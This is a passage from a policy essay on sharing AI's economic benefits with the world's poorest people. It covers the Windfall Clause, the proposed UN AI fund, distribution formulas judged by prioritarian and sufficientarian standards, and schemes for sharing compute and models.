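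A trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message, was more encouraging. Owen Henkel and colleagues followed about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools for eight months. Pupils in some of the schools had two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, and improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the others, a difference the World Bank equates to nearly a year of learning. The tutor cost about $5 per pupil. However, the sessions came on top of normal lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of an extra hour of mathematics a week. Eleven schools is also a small number to compare.

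The other results that the World Bank collects vary in how much they measure:

- In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could use a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children.
- AI analysis of medical images in Bangladesh increased the number of patients screened each day for a diabetic complication by nearly 40%.
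- In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped farmers make better choices about planting and investment.
- A clinical tool in Nigeria tended to recommend too many laboratory tests, following practices common in rich countries.
- An eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in its training images.

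More screening is only useful if patients then get treatment, and few studies follow them that far. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank. The results from Kenya, Ghana and India may also not carry over to the poorest places, because these are lower-middle-income countries with much better networks than Chad.

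Even when these trials succeed, they give little support to the redundancy objection. Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, is a non-profit, and governments or donors pay for many similar tools. Their success shows that AI can help poor people cheaply, but not that companies will profit from doing so.

### Where markets stop

General-purpose chatbots and coding tools already reach people in poor countries who have a smartphone and a decent internet connection and speak a widely used language. An accountant in Nairobi, for example, can use an AI assistant without a benefit-sharing scheme. Markets may also benefit people who never use AI themselves, through cheaper imports or better medicines, though someone would still have to pay for the medicines.

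AI companies improve their models in a language without outside help when enough of its speakers can pay. AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. Companies have less reason to do the same for a language with few speakers who can pay. Some developers in Africa are doing this work themselves, including Lelapa AI, which has trained a small model directly in five African languages. But Fan and Nguyen found that AI's gains were spreading beyond highly paid workers faster in countries where English is an official language, a group that excludes most of francophone Africa.

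Language is a small obstacle compared with the lack of electricity, internet access and literacy. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet connection. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. A better chatbot won't give a school electricity, and a child who can't read can't use a tutor that works by text message. Tools that work offline or over an ordinary voice call avoid some of these obstacles. Nuru, an offline phone app, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did.

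Governments are mostly responsible for electricity and schools, and the poorest governments can't borrow much more. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that developing countries should avoid costly AI industries and concentrate on making AI easier for businesses to adopt. That is sensible advice for Kenya, but in a country where most people have no electricity, adopting AI starts with power lines that the government may be unable to afford.

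Defenders of the market can reply that AI's benefits will reach poor countries in time, as mobile phones did. They may be right, but very poor people would lose a lot of income, relative to what they have, while they waited. Suppose AI would eventually raise an annual income of $700 by 10%. A ten-year delay would cost that person $70 a year, or a full year's income in total. A scheme that ended the delay for less than $700 per person would be worth paying for, even if the market would eventually have brought the same gain.

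## Sharing money from AI

If markets would take years to bring AI's benefits to the poorest people, someone has to pay to get them there sooner, and AI companies' profits are an obvious source. Unlike chips and software, money is also useful to a family without electricity. But companies and governments can easily promise money they don't yet have.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

The Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large future profits, is still one of the most detailed plans for sharing money from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies make the promise long before they have such profits. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be legally binding.

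The clause measures a company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A profit of about 1% of gross world product or more counts as a windfall. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a windfall would start at about $1.2 trillion. A fixed sum would be simpler, but if AI made the world economy much larger, a profit that looks enormous today might become ordinary.

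Payments rise in steps, much like income tax, and each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away | The slice at today's world output |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing | The first $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Everything above $12 trillion |

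O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would give nothing from its first $268 billion, about $24 billion from the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion from the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or a little under 10% of its profit.

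When the paper was written, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to rise above the lowest bracket. Today Alphabet, Google's parent company, would probably owe a token amount. The small early payments are meant to give everyone practice while little is at stake, and to make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

The clause raises little money until a company's profits are far higher than any company earns now. A company would have to earn about $1.65 trillion before tax to owe $100 billion a year.

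The clause also raises little money if profits are spread across many companies. A single company earning $10.8 trillion would owe about $1.9 trillion, but ten companies earning $1.08 trillion each would owe only $96 billion in total. Poor countries would then receive about a twentieth as much, though they would need the money just as much. The clause is designed for a world in which one or two companies come to own much of the economy.

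### Whether the promise would hold

Directors of an American company have to act in the company's interests, so it is unclear whether they may promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there give directors wide discretion over donations but expect gifts to be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, they look to a tax rule that limits deductions for corporate giving to 10% of taxable income. If the windfall were large enough, payments would be well above 10%.

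O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. Those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would be absurd pay for running a small company, but they were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

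The estimate assumes that a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million today. That is roughly 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers and might face less pressure from governments to tax or seize its assets.

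This argument gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. If the company instead has a 20% chance of owing the same sum each year, starting in ten years, the expected cost is about $340 billion. Directors would struggle to defend that as a cheap way to win goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive because a company that expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

They are more tentative about China and say that none of them is an expert in Chinese law. China's company law requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities", which they consider a promising start, but nobody can enforce that provision in court.

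A company that had signed would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways it might try:

- It could move profits to a subsidiary. The clause would count the profits of the whole group, wherever in the world it earned them.
- It could pay the money to shareholders first. American law requires a company to allow for its debts before it pays dividends, and a binding clause would create a debt.
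- It could sell its AI systems to a company that hadn't signed. The sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take a share of that instead.

These answers are fairly convincing, but they don't address a larger problem. A company that spends all its revenue on research reports little profit, so it would owe little even if its shares became immensely valuable. Payments could depend on the company's market value instead, an option O'Keefe and colleagues find promising, but then it might owe money in a year when it made no profit. The clause also can't stop a company's best researchers from leaving to found a new company that never signs it.

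Enforcement would depend largely on the "distributor", the organisation that receives the money and passes it on, because it would be the other party to the contract and could sue. A country such as Chad probably couldn't sue unless the contract gave it that right.

A case from the Belgian Congo shows why that matters. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company there, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government between $22 million and $109 million (in 2015 dollars) for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese, who were meant to benefit, had no claim they could enforce.

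### Who would receive the money

*The Windfall Clause* covers payments in much more detail than recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues take a worldwide scheme as the sensible default but leave open whether to divide the money by state, population or need. An appendix sketches three possible ways to distribute the money.

They set four aims for any such system: do as much good as possible per dollar, answer to outsiders for its decisions, give everyone some voice, and keep the companies willing to take part. The first aim favours the poorest people, since a dollar usually does most for them. The last could work against them, because one way to keep the companies willing is to let the companies influence how the money is spent.

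The clause has other purposes that would also direct money away from the poorest. The money could support people who lose their jobs to AI, many of whom would live in rich countries. It could also compensate the governments and people of countries where an AI company operates, to discourage them from seizing its assets. Neither would do much for a farmer in Chad who has never worked for a company that AI could disrupt.

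A prioritarian can't endorse the clause without seeing the distributor's rules, since the same $488 billion could go to Malawi or to Ohio. A sufficientarian would also object to the timing, because the clause pays when a company becomes extraordinarily rich, whether or not anyone is below the minimum that year. It would pay nothing during a famine if no company had a windfall that year.

### What became of such promises

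OpenAI came closest to putting the idea into practice. In 2019 it capped its earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough.

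Whether this left the non-profit better off depends on how much the company comes to be worth. Suppose, to simplify, that investors had put in $10 billion and could keep at most $1 trillion. If the company were worth $800 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap, while a 26% stake would be worth $208 billion. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the non-profit would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The new arrangement is safer for the non-profit, but the non-profit gives up the most if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the Windfall Clause is meant for.

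Neither arrangement reserved anything for poor countries. The foundation said it would start by spending $25 billion on health, including cures for diseases, and on making society more resilient to AI. A prioritarian could welcome a cheap malaria treatment wherever it was developed, but the foundation has no obligation to choose malaria over a disease that mainly affects old people in rich countries.

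All seven of Anthropic's founders have instead pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). That could become a very large sum. But the pledges appear to let the founders choose the causes, so the poorest people would benefit only if the founders decided to put them first.

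The Windfall Trust's design does better on both tests, because it would pay the poorest first and create an income floor. But the trust cannot make companies contribute, so its rules apply only to money that donors choose to give.

Governments could make companies pay by taxing them or by taking shares for a public fund. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. But such funds usually belong to one country, as would the American ones that OpenAI and Bernie Sanders have proposed. Taxes also mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. A prioritarian would see little value in paying Americans on $60,000 while people elsewhere live on $700, and a sufficientarian would approve only of payments to Americans who don't have enough.

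A public fund could help poor countries if it held shares on their behalf. *The Windfall Clause* describes a version of the clause in which a company that reaches a certain profit or market value has to issue shares to a non-profit. If the non-profit's rules named people in extreme poverty as its beneficiaries, it would have little effect if the company later changed its mind. No leading AI company has adopted this version of the clause.

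### The United Nations' proposed fund

A United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, explains how it might work. The fund would begin with $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly in voluntary contributions from governments and foundations.

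In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion. UN News (2026) reported that he called this a small price, at less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

A summit in Barbados that November urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to use AI. But Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no contributions to the fund, which seems to have a target but no pledged money. The fund is also about to lose its main sponsor, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

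The fund would choose recipients by how little AI capacity they have. The UN's plan sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest, tier 0, have unreliable electricity and internet, little computing power, hardly any AI specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Countries in the top tier build the leading models. The fund would start with tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1, where countries have begun to test AI in schools, clinics or farming. Over two to four years, it would try to move a group of countries up from tier 0.

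The UN expects most of these countries to be least developed, landlocked or small island states. The 92 countries in those groups include many of the world's poorest, but also Barbados, a high-income island state. Lack of AI capacity is related to poverty but is not a measure of it. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

The plan is sufficientarian in form, aiming to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. The fund would close once it met its goals, just as Rawls's duty of assistance has an end. But the minimum is set for countries rather than individuals, and it covers only AI. A country could reach it by opening a national AI centre in the capital while most of its people still lived on less than $3 a day.

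The UN also expects this minimum to cost roughly the same in every country at first, which would heavily favour small countries. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among all 92 vulnerable countries, each would get about $33 million. That is around $3,300 for each inhabitant of Tuvalu and about $1.50 for each inhabitant of Chad. An AI centre has some fixed costs, which gives some reason for equal grants, but a prioritarian would need a good reason to spend about two thousand times as much per person in Tuvalu, the richer country, as in Chad.

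If the same $3 billion were divided equally among people in extreme poverty, each would receive a single payment of $3.70. A fund for AI capacity could easily do more good than that. But a prioritarian would ask whether the gains would reach the poorest people or go mainly to the engineers and officials who received the training.

How the fund pays could also matter. The UN suggests that the fund might release grants when countries reach agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Milestones discourage waste, but a country with few trained administrators may miss them for the same reasons it needed help.

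To raise more money, the UN suggests that technology companies donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The proposal is modelled on a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. France, the main source of that money, collects the charge by law, so the charge is weak evidence that companies would pay voluntarily.

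Bonds could make the money available sooner. Donors would promise payments over ten or twenty years, and investors would lend against those promises so that the fund could spend the money immediately. This method nearly doubled the budget of Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, in the first five years Gavi used it. It suits anyone who thinks poor countries should get help sooner, though donors would still have to repay investors with interest.

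Another suggestion, which would help the poorest less, is for creditors to cancel part of a country's debt on the condition that its government spends an equal amount on AI. Unconditional cancellation would let the government spend the savings on clinics or electricity, which may well do more for people in extreme poverty. A prioritarian would accept the condition only if creditors refused to cancel the debt without it, or if AI was the best use of the money anyway.

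Regional funds may move faster, but they leave gaps. An African summit resolved in 2025 to establish a $60 billion AI fund, although the UN warns that several such announcements don't identify a source for the money. Even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere, including ten least developed countries, might still get nothing. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting a separate initiative with just five countries.

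### Dividing $100 billion a year

None of these proposals has raised a large sum, so the table uses an imaginary $100 billion a year to show the effect of different rules for dividing it. It ignores administrative costs and assumes all the money reaches the intended recipients, which often does not happen with real aid.

| Rule | Yearly payment per person | Amount going to people in extreme poverty |
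|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 8.3 billion people | $12 | $10 billion |
| Equal shares for everyone in low-income countries | About $154 | $50 billion, if half of them are in extreme poverty |
| Equal shares for the 811 million people in extreme poverty | $123 | $100 billion |
| Shares in proportion to priority weight (k = 1) | $87 for someone on $700, $4.76 on $3,000, and one cent on $60,000 | $71 billion |

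Low-income countries have about 650 million people, excluding Ethiopia, which the World Bank temporarily stopped classifying. Including Ethiopia would cut the payment to about $127. The rule is easy to administer because administrators only need to know where someone lives. But it would pay a well-off official in Kampala and give nothing to the poorest people in Nigeria or India.

The last row is based on a simplified world in which 811 million people live on $700 a year, 6.1 billion on $3,000 and 1.4 billion on $60,000. The real distribution is much more varied, but three groups are enough to show how the rule works. Each person's share is proportional to the value of an extra dollar to them, which is 1/income² when k = 1.

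A prioritarian who could choose freely would pick the third rule over this fourth one, even though the fourth looks prioritarian. If a dollar counts 18 times as much for someone on $700 as for someone on $3,000, the fund should send that dollar, and every one after it, to the poorer person until they have caught up. A $100 billion fund is too small for that to happen, since $123 each raises the poorest group to only $823. A utilitarian who thinks that wellbeing is the logarithm of income would also choose the third rule over the fourth. Sharing in proportion to the weights makes sense mainly as a compromise, if the fund needs the support of people who would otherwise get nothing.

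A prioritarian wouldn't choose equal payments to everyone in extreme poverty either, because some of those people are much poorer than others. Suppose 400 million of them live on $500 a year and 411 million on $900. A prioritarian would give the whole $100 billion to the poorer group, raising each person to $750.

A sufficientarian who counts how many people reach the $3-a-day line, or $1,095 a year, would do almost the opposite. Lifting everyone on $900 to the line would cost $80 billion, and the remaining $20 billion would lift about 33 million of the people on $500. That would bring 444 million people out of extreme poverty, compared with none under the prioritarian's plan, but 367 million of the poorest would get nothing. A sufficientarian like Crisp, who gives more weight to people further below the minimum, would side with the prioritarian here.

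The examples so far treat a dollar as worth the same everywhere, but a dollar buys more in a poor country, and the $3 line already adjusts for this. If prices in poor countries are 40% of American ones, the $320 billion needed to bring everyone up to the line would cost a donor about $128 billion, excluding delivery costs. A fund of $100 billion a year would cover most of that.

### A formula from the seabed

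Governments have already tried to write rules for sharing revenue from something no country owns. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats deep-seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority manages them and must share the revenue fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

One part of the treaty resembles the Windfall Clause. When a country extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore, it owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value produced, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7%. The Authority must distribute this money with special regard for developing countries, above all the least developed and the landlocked. The Windfall Clause has no such rule about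 who has a special claim to the money. However, the treaty binds only its members, and the United States has never joined.

Special regard for the poorest still doesn't tell anyone how much to pay them. The Authority's finance committee has therefore studied formulas that start from each country's population and give a larger share to countries with lower average incomes. A simple formula of this kind is:

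a country's share ∝ population × (world average income ÷ the country's average income)^η

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and η sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries. If η is 0, everyone counts equally. If η is 1, a person in a country with an average income of $700 counts 4.3 times as much as one in a country averaging $3,000, which is the ratio a utilitarian uses if wellbeing is the logarithm of income. If η is 2, the ratio is 18, the same as the prioritarian uses with k = 1. If each of the three income groups in the imaginary world were a country, raising η from 1 to 2 would increase the poorest group's share of the $100 billion from $36 billion to $71 billion.

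The formula has two advantages for an AI fund. Governments would argue openly about one number instead of bargaining over each country's payment, and no country would suddenly lose all its money when its average income crossed a line. Countries worried about losing benefits when they leave the UN's list of least developed countries would have less reason to worry.

The formula would still be a poor guide to individual need. A billionaire in Kinshasa and a miner in Katanga would add the same amount to the Democratic Republic of Congo's share, and the government would decide which of them benefited. A prioritarian would want the money to go directly to poor households, or at least want rules on how governments spend it. A sufficientarian would add that the formula has no threshold, so rich countries would keep receiving small payments while people elsewhere went hungry.

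Small countries would object instead that they would get too little. Dividing $100 billion equally per person would give Tuvalu about $120,000 a year, and an η above 0 would give it even less, because people in much poorer countries would count for more. Equal grants to countries from the UN's much smaller fund would give Tuvalu $33 million.

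## Sharing computing power and access to models

Several governments and companies already share computing power or access to models. Computing power is even more concentrated than income. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but has received nearly three-quarters of the AI computing power added since 2022.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that many AI developers use. If Epoch AI's shares apply to that total, the United States has the equivalent of one H100 for every 28 people, compared with one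 for about every 820 in China and one for about every 2,100 in the rest of the world.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

Most countries have no AI chips that customers can rent from a large cloud company. Oxford University researchers checked where nine big American, Chinese and European providers offered such chips at the end of 2024 and found them in only 32 countries, the New York Times reported in June 2025. The count leaves out university machines and small local firms, so some of the more than 150 other countries probably have a few chips. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity of all kinds, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

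These figures show where chips are, which is only a rough guide to who uses them, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions about its own national totals. An engineer in Lusaka, for example, can rent a chip in Frankfurt. A country also may not control the facilities it hosts. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities that take place in a country from those that its own companies run. Vietnam hosts four kinds of activity in the AI supply chain, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese firms are involved in only one. An American-owned data centre in Kenya could similarly raise Kenya's total while serving customers in London.

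### Ways to share it

| What is shared | What the recipient needs | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Donated or subsidised chips | Reliable power, cooling and engineers | Very little after delivery |
| Cloud credits | A good internet connection and some engineers | Everything, at any time |
| A regional data centre | A host with spare power, and fast links to its neighbours | Depends on who owns it |
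| Discounted chatbots and programming interfaces | A phone or computer and an internet connection | Everything, at any time |
| Open-weight models | Hardware and someone who can install them | Nothing already downloaded |
| Tools for neglected languages or needs | Sometimes just a basic phone | Updates, and the service itself if it runs online |

Donors can choose between two kinds of cloud credit. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between services that give engineers direct use of the hardware and services with ready-made tools for building applications without managing servers. Direct use suits experienced engineers who want to train their own models, but ready-made tools will usually reach more people in a country with few specialists.

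Poor countries with cheap electricity, such as those with large rivers, could host regional data centres, but their cost advantage may be small. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) tests this option with a trade model of 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost of compute and cost about the same everywhere, so the cost of producing compute varies by only 12–20% between countries. Modest worries about regulation, financing or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap power. A donor could offset those worries with a subsidy, but much of the money would then pay for imported chips.

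Smaller models avoid much of this expense. The World Bank expects most developing countries to start with off-the-shelf tools, including small models that run offline on almost any hardware. The shortage of text in many languages of poorer countries is harder to fix. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Someone has to collect and check text in neglected languages, so a grant for translators and recordings may help speakers of these languages more than extra chips.

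Access to new open-weight models depends on companies continuing to release them. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* criticized OpenAI and then the French company Mistral for retreating from openness. Both have since released open-weight models again, but neither is obliged to keep doing so.

### Who the existing schemes reach

India runs one of the largest subsidy schemes. Its government approved about $1.2 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, and by late 2025 the mission was offering more than 38,000 chips, mostly in private data centres. Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply to use them for an average of 65 rupees, or about 75 cents, per chip per hour. Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, received 4,096 H100 chips for six months to build a model for Indian languages.

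Even at that price, one chip costs $18 a day, more than nine days' income for someone on $700 a year. Poor Indians can benefit only if somebody builds a service they use. No LDC can benefit directly, because the scheme is for Indians. The scheme is therefore an example of how to subsidise compute rather than how to share it between countries.

The best-known regional project in Africa is commercial. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. It planned to add about 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. Cassava rents its chips to whoever can pay. All five host countries are middle-income and none is an LDC. A firm in Malawi could still rent the chips over the internet without paying for a data centre, but it would have to pay for the compute.

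Italy and the UN Development Programme opened the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in 2025. Its partner countries include least developed countries such as Ethiopia and Mozambique, but also Algeria and Tunisia, which are much richer. The hub mainly connects African start-ups with compute, training and investors. This is useful to start-up founders in Ethiopia, but they are rarely among the country's poorest people.

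American and Chinese programmes are open to more countries, but neither puts the poorest first. In 2024 the US government announced a $100 million partnership to expand access to AI in developing countries. If all of that had gone on compute, it would have covered about half of what Dennis and colleagues estimate Google spent on computing power to train one model, Gemini Ultra. A separate export programme, created by executive order in July 2025, helps groups of American companies sell chips, models and applications abroad as a package. Federal agencies can help finance the sales, but the recipients still have to pay, and the programme has no income test.

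China has promised to support AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries and to give them access to AI products. So far its most widely available contribution may be open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Developers in every LDC can use these, though running the largest ones takes expensive hardware.

Some people want a scheme with a clearer purpose. Participants in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* discussed a compute alliance that would learn from Gavi, the vaccine alliance. In Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, a panel including the Rockefeller Foundation and an Indian official discussed how to pay for wider access. The comparison with Gavi makes compute look easier to share than it is. A vaccine protects a child who can't read and whose village has no electricity, but compute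 doesn't help that child until other people turn it into a service that reaches the village.

### Why compute misses the poorest

An H100 chip in a data centre, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws roughly one kilowatt, or about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a year if it runs constantly. A rural household with a few lamps, a phone, a radio and a fan might use 100. One chip therefore uses as much electricity as 88 such homes, and Cassava's first 3,000 chips would use as much as about 260,000 homes. Africa Confidential reports that a flagship data centre project has been suspended in Kenya, whose grid is much better than Chad's, and treats the suspension as a sign that plans for huge facilities exceed what the continent's grids can supply.

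Cloud credits avoid the need for local power stations, but people still need local internet access to use them. Dennis and colleagues report that in sub-Saharan Africa, 47% of people in towns and cities had internet access in a recent study, compared with 12% in rural areas. Women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. So even in an LDC, men in cities are likely to be the first to use cloud credits.

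Countries also need people who know how to use compute. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers an international body that would bring advanced AI to underserved countries. It concludes that the obstacles to benefiting go well beyond access, so the body would also need to support education, infrastructure and local businesses. The paper leaves open whether this would be an effective way to promote development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that long-term technical and financial help could enable poorer countries to build and run their own compute.

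Middle-income countries such as India and Kenya can therefore use shared compute sooner than LDCs can. Wiaterek and Snoeij make the same point about the most advanced models, which few countries are ready to adopt. If a scheme gives compute to whoever submits the best applications, it will tend to favour these middle-income countries, even if its founders wanted to help LDCs. A quota for LDCs would prevent that, but some of it might go unused.

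Poor people in other countries can still gain indirectly. A developer in Nairobi might use subsidised chips to train a model in Chichewa, which farmers across Malawi might then use by voice call. This is the strongest argument for giving compute to countries that are ready for it. But the developer has no particular reason to choose Chichewa over a language with more customers, so a donor who wants a Chichewa model should pay for one specifically.

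### A dollar of compute or a dollar of something else

Suppose a donor can give a dollar in cash to someone on $700 a year, or spend it on compute for a developer on $12,000. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income and all the benefit stays with the developer, the compute would have to be worth $17 to do as much good as the cash. No ordinary subsidy comes close to that return, and a prioritarian with k = 1 would need the compute to be worth $294.

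Sharing compute does much more good when it supports something that poorer people use. AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each, according to the World Bank. Suppose such a service cost $20 per farmer and a typical farmer lived on $3,000 a year. The donor could instead give the $20 to someone living on $700 a year. To do more good than that gift, the forecasts would have to save the farmer more than about $86 by a utilitarian's count, or about $405 by a prioritarian's. Savings of $560 would meet both thresholds, while savings of $200 would meet only the utilitarian one.

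Compute may be worth very little to people without electricity and internet access. An IMF paper described in Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) estimates that AI could raise the region's output by about 4% over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve. Without those improvements, the gain could be negligible. For someone living on $700 a year, a 4% rise is $28 a year. Electricity would also light homes and keep vaccines cold even if the forecasts about AI were wrong, so it is a safer purchase than compute where people lack it. But connecting a remote house to the grid can cost more than its occupants earn in a year, and cash or a small solar panel may help them more.

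The rules for dividing benefits lead to different choices here:

| Test | What usually comes first | When compute could come first |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for the worst off | Cash or electricity for the poorest people | A service brings them far more than it costs |
| A minimum, counting people who reach it | Whatever cheaply lifts people just below the line, often internet access | A service raises those people's incomes more cheaply |
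| A minimum, giving weight to deep shortfalls | Cash, food or basic electricity | A service reaches people far below the line |
| Equal shares | Cash, because everyone can use it | Everyone would get a usable share of the compute |
| Reward for contribution | Cash, which contributors can spend as they like | The contributors would rather have chips |
| Duties at home | Whatever compatriots need most | A national scheme such as India's meets that need |
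| Strategic value | Whatever the useful partner wants | The giver wants to be able to withdraw it |

A donor who puts the poorest first should therefore start by choosing which service to provide. If a tutor or a forecasting tool needs compute, the donor can buy it wherever the chips are. Starting with a data centre and hoping that useful services will follow is a much riskier use of money meant for the poor.

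### Wide access and security

Sharing compute and models widely could also make dangerous capabilities easier to get. Chips used to train a model of crop diseases can also train one that finds weaknesses in other people's software. A body set up to share advanced AI with poorer countries would have to spread access widely, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recognises that this could also spread dangerous technology. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that states may find it harder to agree on responsible uses of compute if many of them have large amounts.

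The usual reply is that access can be partial. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains and access to them "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries in the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, need before they can benefit. The Initiative's related proposal for a summit in India, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, again balances wide access against non-proliferation and includes practical steps such as mapping the harms AI could do in particular places.

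A framework that includes all three aims lets a donor match the form of access to the risk. A health ministry in Malawi could freely download a small model that reads X-rays, since it would be of little use to an attacker. The ministry's staff could use a powerful chatbot through a company that filters dangerous requests and closes abusive accounts. Developers who wanted to build on the chatbot's model might have to prove their identity, and the company might refuse to release the weights to anyone.

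The poorest people would lose little if access were graded in this way, since most of what could help them soon is among the safest to share. Dennis and colleagues single out basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals as promising, low-risk places to start. Engineers in countries like Brazil and India who want to study or change the most capable models have more to lose.

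The objection is stronger for open-weight models. If a released model turned out to help people make weapons, nobody could withdraw it, and poor countries with weak health systems or badly protected computers might suffer most. A prioritarian should give those harms extra weight too. But a company could use the same argument to protect its business, so the case for keeping a model closed should rest on tests of what that model can do.

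Checks can also exclude people by accident. A small charity may not have the documents a cloud company asks for. A company may also find it cheaper to block a whole country than to screen customers there, so graded access is fair to the poorest only if someone pays for the screening.

### The American rule on remote chips

Governments also limit access to chips by law, and since November 2026 the United States has extended its limits to chips that foreign companies use remotely. Existing rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the American agency that controls sensitive exports, says its new rule is meant to close this gap.

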